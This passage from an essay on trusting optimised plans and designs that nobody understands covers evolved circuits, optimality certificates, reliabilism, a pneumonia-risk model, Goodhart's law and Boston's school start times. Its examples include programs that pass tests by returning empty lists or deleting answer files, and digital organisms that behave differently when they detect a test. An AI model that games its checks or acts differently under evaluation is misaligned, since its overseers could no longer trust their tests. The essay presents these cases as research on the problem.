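Thompson found these weaknesses by testing. Nobody had to understand the circuit to discover that heat disrupted it. He later built wider tests into the search. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), he described a set-up that scored each candidate on several chips. The chips came from different factories, and he kept some hot and others cold. He called the full range of conditions that a circuit must tolerate its *operational envelope*. A circuit that exploited the quirks of one chip scored badly on the others, so evolution favoured circuits that worked on all of them.

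Chip designers take a similar precaution. Saha and colleagues warn that a neural network's errors can mislead the search, because an algorithm that looks for good predictions will also find patterns that the network wrongly predicts will work well. In one of their examples, adding a single square of metal substantially changed how much of the signal got through, so an engineer can't assume that a pattern will work just because a nearly identical one did. To guard against such errors, they run the full simulation during the search and again at the end. These checks make the design more trustworthy, but they don't make it easier to understand.

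A simulator can replace a physical test only if it includes the effects that matter. An ordinary digital simulation of Thompson's circuit would have shown the disconnected cells doing nothing.

Testing time grows quickly with the number of conditions that may affect a circuit. Suppose there are eight, such as temperature, supply voltage and age, and engineers want to try five settings of each. That makes 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Thompson's test used ten half-second bursts of sound, so it took about five seconds, and running it on every combination would take 23 days. With twelve conditions it would take nearly 39 years.

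Engineers avoid most of this testing by using what they know about the design. In a clocked circuit of that period, heat and low voltage slowed the cells, and the danger was that a signal would not settle in time. An engineer could therefore test the circuit at high temperature and low voltage and, if it passed, infer that signals would also settle in time under milder conditions. Nobody could make that inference about Thompson's first circuit. It might have worked at 20 °C and 40 °C but failed at 30 °C, and the only way to find out was to test it at 30 °C. Testing can therefore replace understanding, but people who understand a design need far fewer tests.

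Testers need some knowledge to decide what to test. Thompson tried his circuit at different temperatures because people who work with chips know that heat affects them. If the circuit had also been sensitive to a nearby radio transmitter, he might never have thought to check. Someone who understood the circuit would have a better chance of spotting the danger.

People can understand a design and still overlook conditions in which it will fail. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have explained what each part was for, but the bridge collapsed in 1940 because they had not considered how a steady wind could make the deck twist. A thoroughly tested design that nobody understands may well be safer than one that people understand.

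The antenna is the easiest of these designs to test because it has no moving parts and its signal depends mainly on its shape, the frequency and the spacecraft around it. Engineers can measure the signal in every direction that matters. Flight-qualification tests usually expose the hardware to vibration, heat, cold and vacuum, which are most of the conditions it will face during launch and in orbit. It is hard to name anything the mission would have gained from knowing the reason for each bend.

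Chips are more complicated, and Sengupta's group still tries to understand them. Its newer design system has one mode for highly unconventional layouts and another for more traditional ones, which Electronics For You describes as easier to analyse, debug and validate. A pass-or-fail test helps least with debugging, because it doesn't show which part of a failed chip is at fault. An engineer who doesn't know what the parts do can then only order a new design. NASA's team could do that when the antenna's requirements changed, because the satellites were still on the ground.

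## Knowing that a plan is good without understanding it

NASA's engineers could measure their antenna before launch, but a dispatcher can't test tomorrow's delivery round tonight. Even if they could, the test would show only how long the round takes, not whether a shorter one exists. Someone who wants to rely on such a plan without understanding it can look for a proof that the plan is good or, failing that, check how well earlier plans from the same source turned out.

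### A proof in one line

A bakery has to decide how many batches of bread (x) and cakes (y) to make this morning. In tens of dollars, a batch of bread earns 3 and a batch of cakes earns 2, so the objective is to maximise 3x + 2y. Neither number can be negative, and there are three other constraints:

| What limits the bakery | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Each batch needs an hour in the oven, which is free for 4 hours | x + y ≤ 4 |
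| A batch of bread takes 1 hour of staff time and a batch of cakes takes 3, and the staff have 6 hours | x + 3y ≤ 6 |
| The shop can sell at most 3 batches of bread | x ≤ 3 |

A program returns x = 3, y = 1, which meets every constraint and scores 11. The baker can prove that no plan does better without knowing how the program found this one. She doubles the oven constraint to get 2x + 2y ≤ 8, then adds the bread constraint, x ≤ 3:

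$$3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x \le 8 + 3 = 11$$

Every permitted plan obeys both constraints, so none can score more than 11. This proof would hold even if the program had guessed its answer at random.

A *certificate* is a short piece of evidence that lets someone check that a plan is optimal without repeating the search. Here it consists of three multipliers: 2 for the oven, 0 for staff time and 1 for bread.

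The method works for any *linear program*, a problem whose objective and constraints only multiply quantities by fixed numbers and add them up. In general, the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. Here x lists the quantities to choose, and c lists what each one earns. Each row of A shows how much of one resource the quantities use, and b lists how much of each resource there is. To build a certificate, choose a multiplier for each constraint, none of them negative, so that the multiplied constraints add up to at least the objective. If u lists the multipliers, this means Aᵀu ≥ c. Every permitted plan then satisfies

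$$c^{T}x \;\le\; u^{T}Ax \;\le\; u^{T}b$$

The first inequality holds because no quantity is negative, and the second because no multiplier is negative. Mathematicians call this result *weak duality*. Any suitable multipliers give an upper limit on the score, however they were found.

A plan that reaches the ceiling is optimal. If a plan falls short, another plan can beat it by at most the difference. A baker who made two batches of bread and one of cakes would score 8, and would know that she was missing at most 3. This is useful for best-found plans, which otherwise come with no measure of how far they are from the optimum.

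### Two certificates for the same plan

The multipliers can mislead the baker if she treats them as an explanation. She would gain nothing by renting another hour of oven time, because after making the bread her staff have three hours left, which is only enough for one batch of cakes. Yet the multipliers could suggest to her that staff time doesn't matter and that the oven is what limits the bakery, since another hour of oven time would raise the ceiling by 2.

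A different certificate proves this. It uses two-thirds of the staff constraint and seven-thirds of the bread constraint:

$$3x + 2y = \tfrac{2}{3}(x + 3y) + \tfrac{7}{3}x \le 4 + 7 = 11$$

Oven time doesn't appear in it, so the ceiling stays at 11 however long the oven is free. Both certificates are correct, but a baker who had seen only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what to change. Someone who understood the plan would know that oven time and staff time run out together, so the bakery needs more of both to make more cakes without giving up any bread.

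### A tour of 85,900 cities

Many planning problems need whole-number answers. For example, a van can't take half of one road and half of another. In these problems, the best ceiling from multipliers alone may lie above the best possible score, so proving that a plan is optimal takes more work. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which is the van's problem without the deadline. It asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved it for 49 cities in the United States. They printed the tour in one figure and the proof that it was optimal in the next.

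*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof for a much larger problem, whose "cities" are points on a computer chip. A program called LKH had already found a tour 142,382,641 units long, but LKH does not prove that its tours are optimal. Another program, Concorde, proved that no shorter tour exists.

Because the aim is to minimise length, Concorde needed a lower bound on the length of any tour. It started from an easier problem, which required two links at every city but allowed fractions of links and separate loops. Every real tour is also a permitted solution to this problem, so the best solution can't be longer than the shortest tour. Concorde then raised the bound by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies. With the 18,312 constraints in the certificate, the bound was about 142,381,678, less than 1,000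 units below the length of the tour.

Concorde closed the gap by splitting the problem into cases. A tour that enters a group of cities must also leave it, so it crosses the group's boundary an even number of times, either exactly twice or at least four times. Each case has its own floor, often higher than the floor before the split. Concorde kept splitting until every floor was above 142,382,640. All distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

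This computation took more than 136 years of processor time. Checking the certificate took about 569 hours (24 days). Nearly all of that time went on confirming 826 constraints that matched no known type, while calculating the floors for all the cases took 70 seconds. The 6,646-line checking program doesn't depend on Concorde's multipliers being exact, because it adjusts any that break the rules before calculating a floor.

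The baker could follow her proof, but nobody could follow this one by reading it, because the certificate fills 32 megabytes. People who accept the result rely on the checking program and the computers that ran it, and they still can't say why the tour goes where it does. But they are relying on far less than 136 years of computation, and mathematicians rely on checking programs in a similar way when they accept a machine-checked proof.

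### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a plan is optimal only for the formula and numbers used. If a batch of cakes takes four hours of staff time, more than the figure used in the formula, the bakery's optimal plan needs seven hours from people who have six, and the cakes won't be ready even though the proof is correct.

Even the 85,900-city problem has a small gap of this kind. Its rules round every distance up to a whole number, which adds less than one unit per link but could lengthen the whole tour by up to 0.06 per cent. The proof shows that no tour is shorter by the rounded distances, but another might be slightly shorter by the exact ones. For most uses this wouldn't matter. A delivery firm that used last month's driving times could have a much larger error in its data and still get a valid certificate. The certificate also wouldn't show whether the formula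 left out something people wanted.

So somebody still has to understand the formula and the data, even if nobody understands the plan. The baker can ask her staff how long the cakes take, but a planner who inherits thousands of constraints that colleagues wrote over ten years may find the formula almost as hard to understand as the plan.

Many plans, including Simon's school, come without any certificate. Anyone who wants to rely on them has to look at where they came from.

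### Judging a plan by its source

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of simulations that have too many steps for anyone to check. Their answer, *computational reliabilism*, is that researchers are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. This adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, because a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable one makes it more likely that the next cup will be good.

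In Goldman's theory, people don't have to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want more than that, because scientists do give reasons for trusting their methods. They describe four sources of such reasons, all of which could apply to the van firm's 40-stop rounds. One is verification and validation. The firm can check that the program adds up minutes correctly and that its predicted times match the drivers' actual times. Another is robustness, which here would mean that a program built differently recommends rounds of about the same length. Their example is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the population model predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more people would be affected.

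The firm can also look at the history of the program and its techniques, including failures. Finally, it can ask an expert, such as a dispatcher who would notice a round much longer than expected. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. They can't say how much each source should count.

NASA tested the antenna design that flew, whereas the van firm gets a new plan every day. The firm's record covers the program's earlier plans, so it supports tomorrow's plan only if tomorrow is enough like the days before.

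Ruling out rare failures also takes a long record. Suppose the program has produced 300 rounds without missing a deadline. A program that failed on average once in every 100 rounds would have a run like that only about 5 per cent of the time, so the firm can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than that. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 rounds without a failure, which would take 82 years at one round a day.

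### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended relying on opaque systems by pointing to the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often than the other participants.

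London accepts that explanation works well in some fields, such as structural engineering, where engineers know enough about materials and loads to explain why a bridge will stand. But where people know little about causes, as in much of medicine, he thinks careful testing matters more than explanation. If a simpler model is less accurate, patients may go undiagnosed, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. He also wants trials comparing it with current practice before hospitals adopt it, and continued checks afterwards.

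The example of aspirin is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks people should never rely on what they don't understand. It gives less support to opaque plans, because aspirin is the same drug every time and millions of people have taken it. Even with that long record, health authorities didn't warn until the early 1980s that aspirin might cause Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that can kill children recovering from viral infections. But researchers hadn't found the danger by understanding the drug either, although they had known for about a decade how it relieves pain.

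### When the next case is different

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after launch and destroyed itself. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses it as an example of a reliable system that failed. The navigation software included parts that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a different flight path, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software's 16-bit format. The software's record on Ariane 4 showed no sign of this problem, but an engineer who knew about the format could have predicted it.

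A system's record in one country may also not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of Watson's recommendations came close to local doctors' judgement. The local doctors could have been mistaken, but a hospital in Seoul still could not assume that the American results would apply to its patients.

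Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, ranks reliabilism among the leading theories of justification but acknowledges that it faces well-known problems. One is the *generality problem* of how to decide which cases count as the same process. The Ariane software could be described as software that had worked on earlier rockets, or as software that had never flown at such a high horizontal velocity. Its record was good under the first description and non-existent under the second. To choose between them, someone had to know that velocity mattered.

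### The asthma rule

A good score can also hide a harmful pattern in the cases that people did test. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that investigated whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

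Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

The project also tried a system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, asthmatics were at much higher risk.

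Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die if they go to intensive care, and 30 per cent die if they stay at home. A model trained on hospital records would correctly predict a risk of 5 per cent. A hospital that used this prediction to send asthmatics home would raise their risk to 30 per cent. The prediction is accurate only as long as asthmatics keep going to intensive care.

More testing on the same kind of records would not have revealed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so a model that had learned the asthma rule would score better than one that hadn't. To find it, someone had to know how doctors treated asthmatics with pneumonia and see that a model was using asthma to lower its estimate of risk.

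Nobody saw this pattern in the neural networks. The researchers assumed the networks had learned it because the rule-based system had, and they never used the networks on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, for example by leaving it out of the data, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home too. So the researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

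Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It graphs each feature's effect on risk, and it scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and it treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A later conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and suggests that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns without anyone noticing.

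London has a good reply. He argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. Those are different tasks, and the tests covered only the first, so he would test the second separately. He also warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes.

But a trial of the second task could have harmed patients before anyone noticed the problem. The project planned a clinical trial, and its researchers thought the neural networks too risky to include. Because they could read a model, they found at least one danger without exposing anyone to it.

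They couldn't learn the right number by reading the model, though. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the effect of asthma to zero or making it positive. Zero would still be too low if asthma raises the risk for untreated patients. Choosing a positive number requires knowing how often untreated patients with asthma die, and the records contain little information about that because so few went untreated.

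### How reliabilists respond

Durán agrees that a high score isn't enough. In *Beyond transparency*, he discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets. Durán argues that this still gives no reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face. For him, reliability also depends on whether a system uses sound scientific concepts and whether its results stand up to debate among experts and the public.

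His answer deals with the face classifier, but it still requires some understanding, because people have to know something about what a system measures to judge whether it uses sound concepts.

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek use, raised a different objection in 2020, that a single error can be serious enough to undermine trust in a system even if it barely changes the system's average. Durán replied in 2025 with several conditions for keeping, suspending or withdrawing trust. If a program makes a serious error, people should run it again under similar conditions. The error is probably systematic if it recurs, but may have been bad luck if it doesn't. If conditions change, people should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. For example, border guards should stop relying on a face recognition system designed for uncovered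 faces when travellers start wearing masks. People should also drop a reason for trusting a program when they learn of a better one that undermines it.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, a system that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. To find problems like this, Durán relies on outside scrutiny, such as a doctor checking the patient's history.

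These rules are sensible, but most help only after someone has noticed the relevant fact. To see why masks matter, border guards need to know that the system measures distances between parts of the face. Rerunning a program that does the same sums every time will produce the same bad route. That shows the error wasn't a passing fault, but it doesn't show what caused it. In the pneumonia study, the researchers found good reason to distrust the neural networks by reading a different model. Durán doubts that his conditions cover every case.

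### What people still need to know

The recent debate is moving towards partial understanding. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that people can't judge a system's reliability without considering some features of the system itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments in medicine. It finds a compelling case against letting black-box algorithms act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

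Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that reliability also depends on the user. Their example is a rescue robot that helps police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a map of radiation, which currently works for solid sources but not for a contaminated laboratory, for example. An officer can use the map without knowing how the software computes it, but does have to know about this limit. Schmidt and Blatt add that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes, so a rate acceptable for a delivery round may be far too low for a radiation map.

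Most users can't investigate such limits themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, how those parts interact, what problems the developers expect and what has been done about them. This is much less than an account of every step, but someone could have learned from it that Ariane's software stored a velocity-related number in 16 bits.

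Track records and certificates can also make up for each other's gaps. The van firm could get a certificate that no permitted round is shorter, given the driving times in its database, and then compare those times with how long the drivers actually took over the past few months. With both the search and the data checked, nobody would need to know why the bakery comes twenty-third. Somebody would still need to know about the street market that opens on Saturday, because it is in neither the database nor the record.

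## When the score leaves out part of the purpose

Suppose the van firm has accurate driving times and a certificate that no permitted round involves less driving. The round could still be bad, because the firm's formula counts driving time but not time spent at each stop. The hotel's loading bay fills up mid-morning, and the school shuts its gate during break. The program has no information about those times, which the old dispatcher's rounds avoided, although he never told anyone why.

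The firm asks the program for 40-stop rounds that need less driving than the dispatcher's. It finds five, with these invented figures:

| Round | Driving minutes saved | Extra minutes at the doors | Minutes saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| E | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The program returns the round with the least driving that it has found so far. If it stops after A, B and C, it returns C, and the firm saves 10 minutes. A longer search that also finds D gets a better score but saves the firm only 6 minutes. If the search goes on to E, which could be the optimal plan, the score improves again, but the van gets home five minutes later than it did under the dispatcher.

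The program first reduces driving by cutting out detours, which adds no waiting at the doors. After that, it can reduce driving further only by visiting places at the hours the dispatcher avoided. If waiting were unrelated to driving time, a stronger search would not make the waiting worse on average. The gap widens here because these further cuts in driving lengthen the waits.

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had held for years broke down once policymakers tried to use them for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more generally, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Driving time was a fairly good guide to the quality of the dispatcher's rounds because he also considered other things, but it became a poor guide once a program minimised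 it and ignored everything else.

### High scores without jumping

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

Peter Krcah wanted virtual creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes a tall tower that stood still. So he changed the formula to reward the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, because a motionless tower would then score almost nothing.

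Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up. Because the foot had started as the lowest block, the formula recorded a huge jump.

Another case is GenProg, which repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to them and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In a different experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring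 program then gave every candidate full marks.

The testers wanted the sorted list to contain the original numbers, but they had written their tests for human programmers, who would never have offered an empty list as a repair. Lehman and colleagues observe that experts often fail to exclude solutions that are too ridiculous for them to think of. In another of their examples, an algorithm designed an optical system that met every formal requirement but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

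### Boston's school start times

Such omissions are more serious when a plan affects real people than in a simulation. In 2017 Boston Public Schools used an algorithm to plan school start times for tens of thousands of children.

The district had held a competition for better ways to route its school buses and rearrange its start times. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes their routing algorithm, which assigned pupils to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. In the summer of 2017 the algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent.

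Start times also affect how many buses a district needs. A bus that has dropped children at one school can collect children for another only if the second school starts late enough. The cost of a school's start time therefore depends on other schools' start times, much as the best place for one department in the Regensburg hospital depended on where the others went.

The team searched for start times that kept transport costs down and also served the district's other aims. According to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district mainly wanted high schools to start later, because research had linked later starts to better results and health. It also wanted every elementary school to finish by 4 p.m., and it promised to put its transport savings back into the school system.

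The School Committee approved the plan on 6 December. The plan gave 105 of the city's 125 schools new start times from the following autumn (WBUR, 2017). More than 94 per cent of pupils in grades 7 to 12 would start at 8 a.m. or later, up from 27 per cent (Associated Press, 2017). But the district said it could control transport costs only by moving elementary schools earlier, and some would start at 7:15 a.m. A city councillor counted 17 elementary schools whose times would change by two hours or more (*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*, 2017).

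About 200 opponents reportedly went to a committee meeting, and nearly 9,000 people signed an online petition. Seth Davis, a father, said in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* that a 2 o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. Other parents objected to having to pay for more after-school care. Langdon White, whose children already had lunch before 11, asked in WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017) whether they would now eat by 10. But many high school pupils and their parents celebrated, and Maggie Mancuso, who had three children at the same school as White's, looked forward to having them home earlier.

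The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as fairer. Under the old timetable, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that the new plan would bring the figure to just under half for every group. The plan would have made early starts more equal by making them more common in all three groups.

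Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December, 16 days after the vote. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes his letter to families, in which he wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### What the parents understood

Bertsimas later told an audience that people find it hard to see the big picture when a change is bad for their own children, K-12 Dive reports. One parent, Erin Birmingham, did attack the algorithm itself, telling officials that it didn't work and didn't value the city's children, according to a news report reposted by the parents' group QUEST.

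But most of the reported objections were about the time of day. Parents didn't need to know how the algorithm worked to realise that nobody would be at home at 2 o'clock. Even Birmingham may have objected mainly to the goals the algorithm was given. And a parent could understand the plan's wider benefits, including more sleep for teenagers and fewer buses, and still think they weren't worth losing her job.

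Few parents could have explained how the routing algorithm chose the bus routes, yet the district used it for two years running and kept working with the MIT team. If people had rejected the start times mainly because the method was opaque, the routes should have caused similar trouble. The comparison is imperfect because a new bus route usually disrupts a family much less than a school day that starts two hours earlier, but that difference also suggests that the effects mattered more than the method.

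Parents probably knew much less about why their own school's start time had to change. The district could have told them, for example, how many extra buses it would need to keep the old time. That might have persuaded some of them, especially if they had also had more time to rearrange their work. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* describes parents as unprepared for such sudden changes. News reports quote too few people to show how many would have changed their minds. Still, the evidence suggests that parents rejected the plan mainly because they understood what it would do to them.

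Chang's letter suggests that the district had underestimated the disruption, so part of the problem was that the plan's objective gave too little weight to something people cared about. People's interests also conflicted. Even if a formula measured teenagers' sleep and parents' working hours perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Noticing what is missing

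Understanding a plan can help people notice what its objective omits, though it may not be necessary. Someone who knew that round E saves driving by reaching the school during break would spot the problem before the van left the depot, while someone who saw only a list of 40 stops and a good score would not.

But a driver would also find this out by trying round E and having to wait at a locked gate. Krcah discovered what was wrong with his creatures by watching them, and Boston's parents only had to read the new times. They all needed to know what they wanted and see what they were getting, but not to know why the search had produced that result.

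Sometimes only an expert can see what the score leaves out. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard criterion in geology, but an expert said that nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them, because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. A novice might have accepted them. The expert needed to understand geology to see the problem, but did not need to understand the algorithm's search.

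People can find omissions without understanding a plan if someone notices its effects, connects them with the plan and can still get it changed. This was possible in Boston because the district published the new school times months before they were due to take effect. Parents could work out how their afternoons would change, and the district dropped the plan before any child had to get up earlier.

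Earlier consultation had not prevented the problem. The district counted 17 meetings over 18 months, though parents called the outreach underwhelming. People at a meeting can agree that teenagers need more sleep without knowing that their own six-year-old must be at school by 7:15. They can give much more useful feedback on a draft timetable than on a list of aims.

### When feedback comes too late

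Feedback is a poor safeguard when the first sign of trouble is the harm itself. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments. It assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year, although many people on benefits have seasonal or insecure work.

Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the algorithm treats her as if she had earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, and may send her a bill for benefits she was entitled to. The government could learn about the mistake from her complaint, but only after demanding money she didn't owe. Anyone who knew the rule and knew that some work is seasonal could have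 predicted the mistake.

Some effects also appear too late for the score to include them. A plan that saves money by inspecting bridges less often may look excellent for twenty years. By the time a bridge fails, the people who approved the plan may have retired, and nobody can undo the damage.

A trial can also give the wrong answer if the plan behaves differently while being tested. People who test AI agents worry about this too. Charles Ofria, another contributor to Lehman and colleagues' collection, was studying how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations. To stop mutations from making the organisms replicate faster, his system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent.

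Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test had therefore removed only the fast organisms that still replicated quickly during it. When he varied the inputs, some organisms still got through because they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. He solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment and removing organisms there.

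Goodhart's law can also apply to trials. If people use a trial's results to decide which candidates survive, the search optimises for those results too. People can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of the search, but they need some idea of how a candidate might pass a test without doing what they want.

### Reasons for the people affected

Even if feedback catches every serious omission, the people affected may still want to know why a plan treats them as it does. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it. He uses "algocracy" for government that algorithms organise and constrain. He argues that if officials increasingly rely on systems too complex for anyone to follow, public decisions will lose legitimacy even if the results improve.

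Danaher considers an algorithm that picks people for tax investigations. He doesn't think it is enough to tell people that it finds likely tax evaders. They should be able to examine the factors it uses, although they don't need every detail.

Danaher also counts good outcomes in an algorithm's favour. It might recover tax that overworked officials would miss, or show less bias than they do. He discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that a privileged majority may distrust algorithms because it expects human officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't endorse this, but it might apply to Boston, where Chang was defending an equal share of early starts to a mostly white audience. But the plan would have meant more early starts for Black and Latino children too, so parents could oppose it without wanting to protect an advantage.

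Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation in institutions that people can't avoid, because they need explanations to tell decision-makers what matters to them, adapt their behaviour to the rules and challenge mistakes. She calls this *informed self-advocacy*. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs after a complex and secret model rated their teaching. Bax asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure that the officials themselves couldn't explain.

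For this purpose, Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the general rules and the reasons for them. To improve their own results, they also need to know what tends to cause better ones. She doesn't require decision-makers to explain every step of a computation, which would be too burdensome and help few people. In the Australian case, knowing the general method was enough to reveal the mistake.

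An optimised timetable is harder to explain in this way because it may not follow a general rule for setting start times. Two very similar schools could start at different times because the district needs the same bus for both. But the district could rerun the program with a school kept at its old time, then tell parents how many more buses that would require and which other schools would have to move. Parents could use this information to argue their case, which would be especially strong if the new timetable scored just as well. That can happen when many plans share the best score, as they did in Regensburg.

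European law now requires something similar for some decisions about individuals. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. The credit firm told her little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied.

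The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the firm might meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm also cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the firm must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

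This right is meant to let people challenge automated decisions that use their personal data and significantly affect them. It would probably not cover a citywide school timetable or Simon's floor plan.

### Whether people meet the same standard

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that such demands can hold algorithms to an unfairly high standard. People also make decisions by processes that nobody can inspect, and the reasons they give are often rationalisations. If society accepts this from judges and officials, it should not insist on seeing the inner workings of a machine whose decisions can be explained at least as well. Zerilli and his colleagues do support a right to explanation, but they think it should cover the kind of reasons people give one another.

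Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found in three experiments that people seem to demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms, but this doesn't settle whether they are right to do so. Boston's old timetable is a good example for Zerilli's side, since people drew it up and it was still unfair. Black children were about three times as likely as white children to start school before 8 a.m.

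Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human and machine opacity differ in an important way, because people's hidden thought processes are fairly similar and stable, and long experience has shown roughly what to expect from them. An algorithm's hidden processes can vary much more and can lead to results no person would choose. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain situations.

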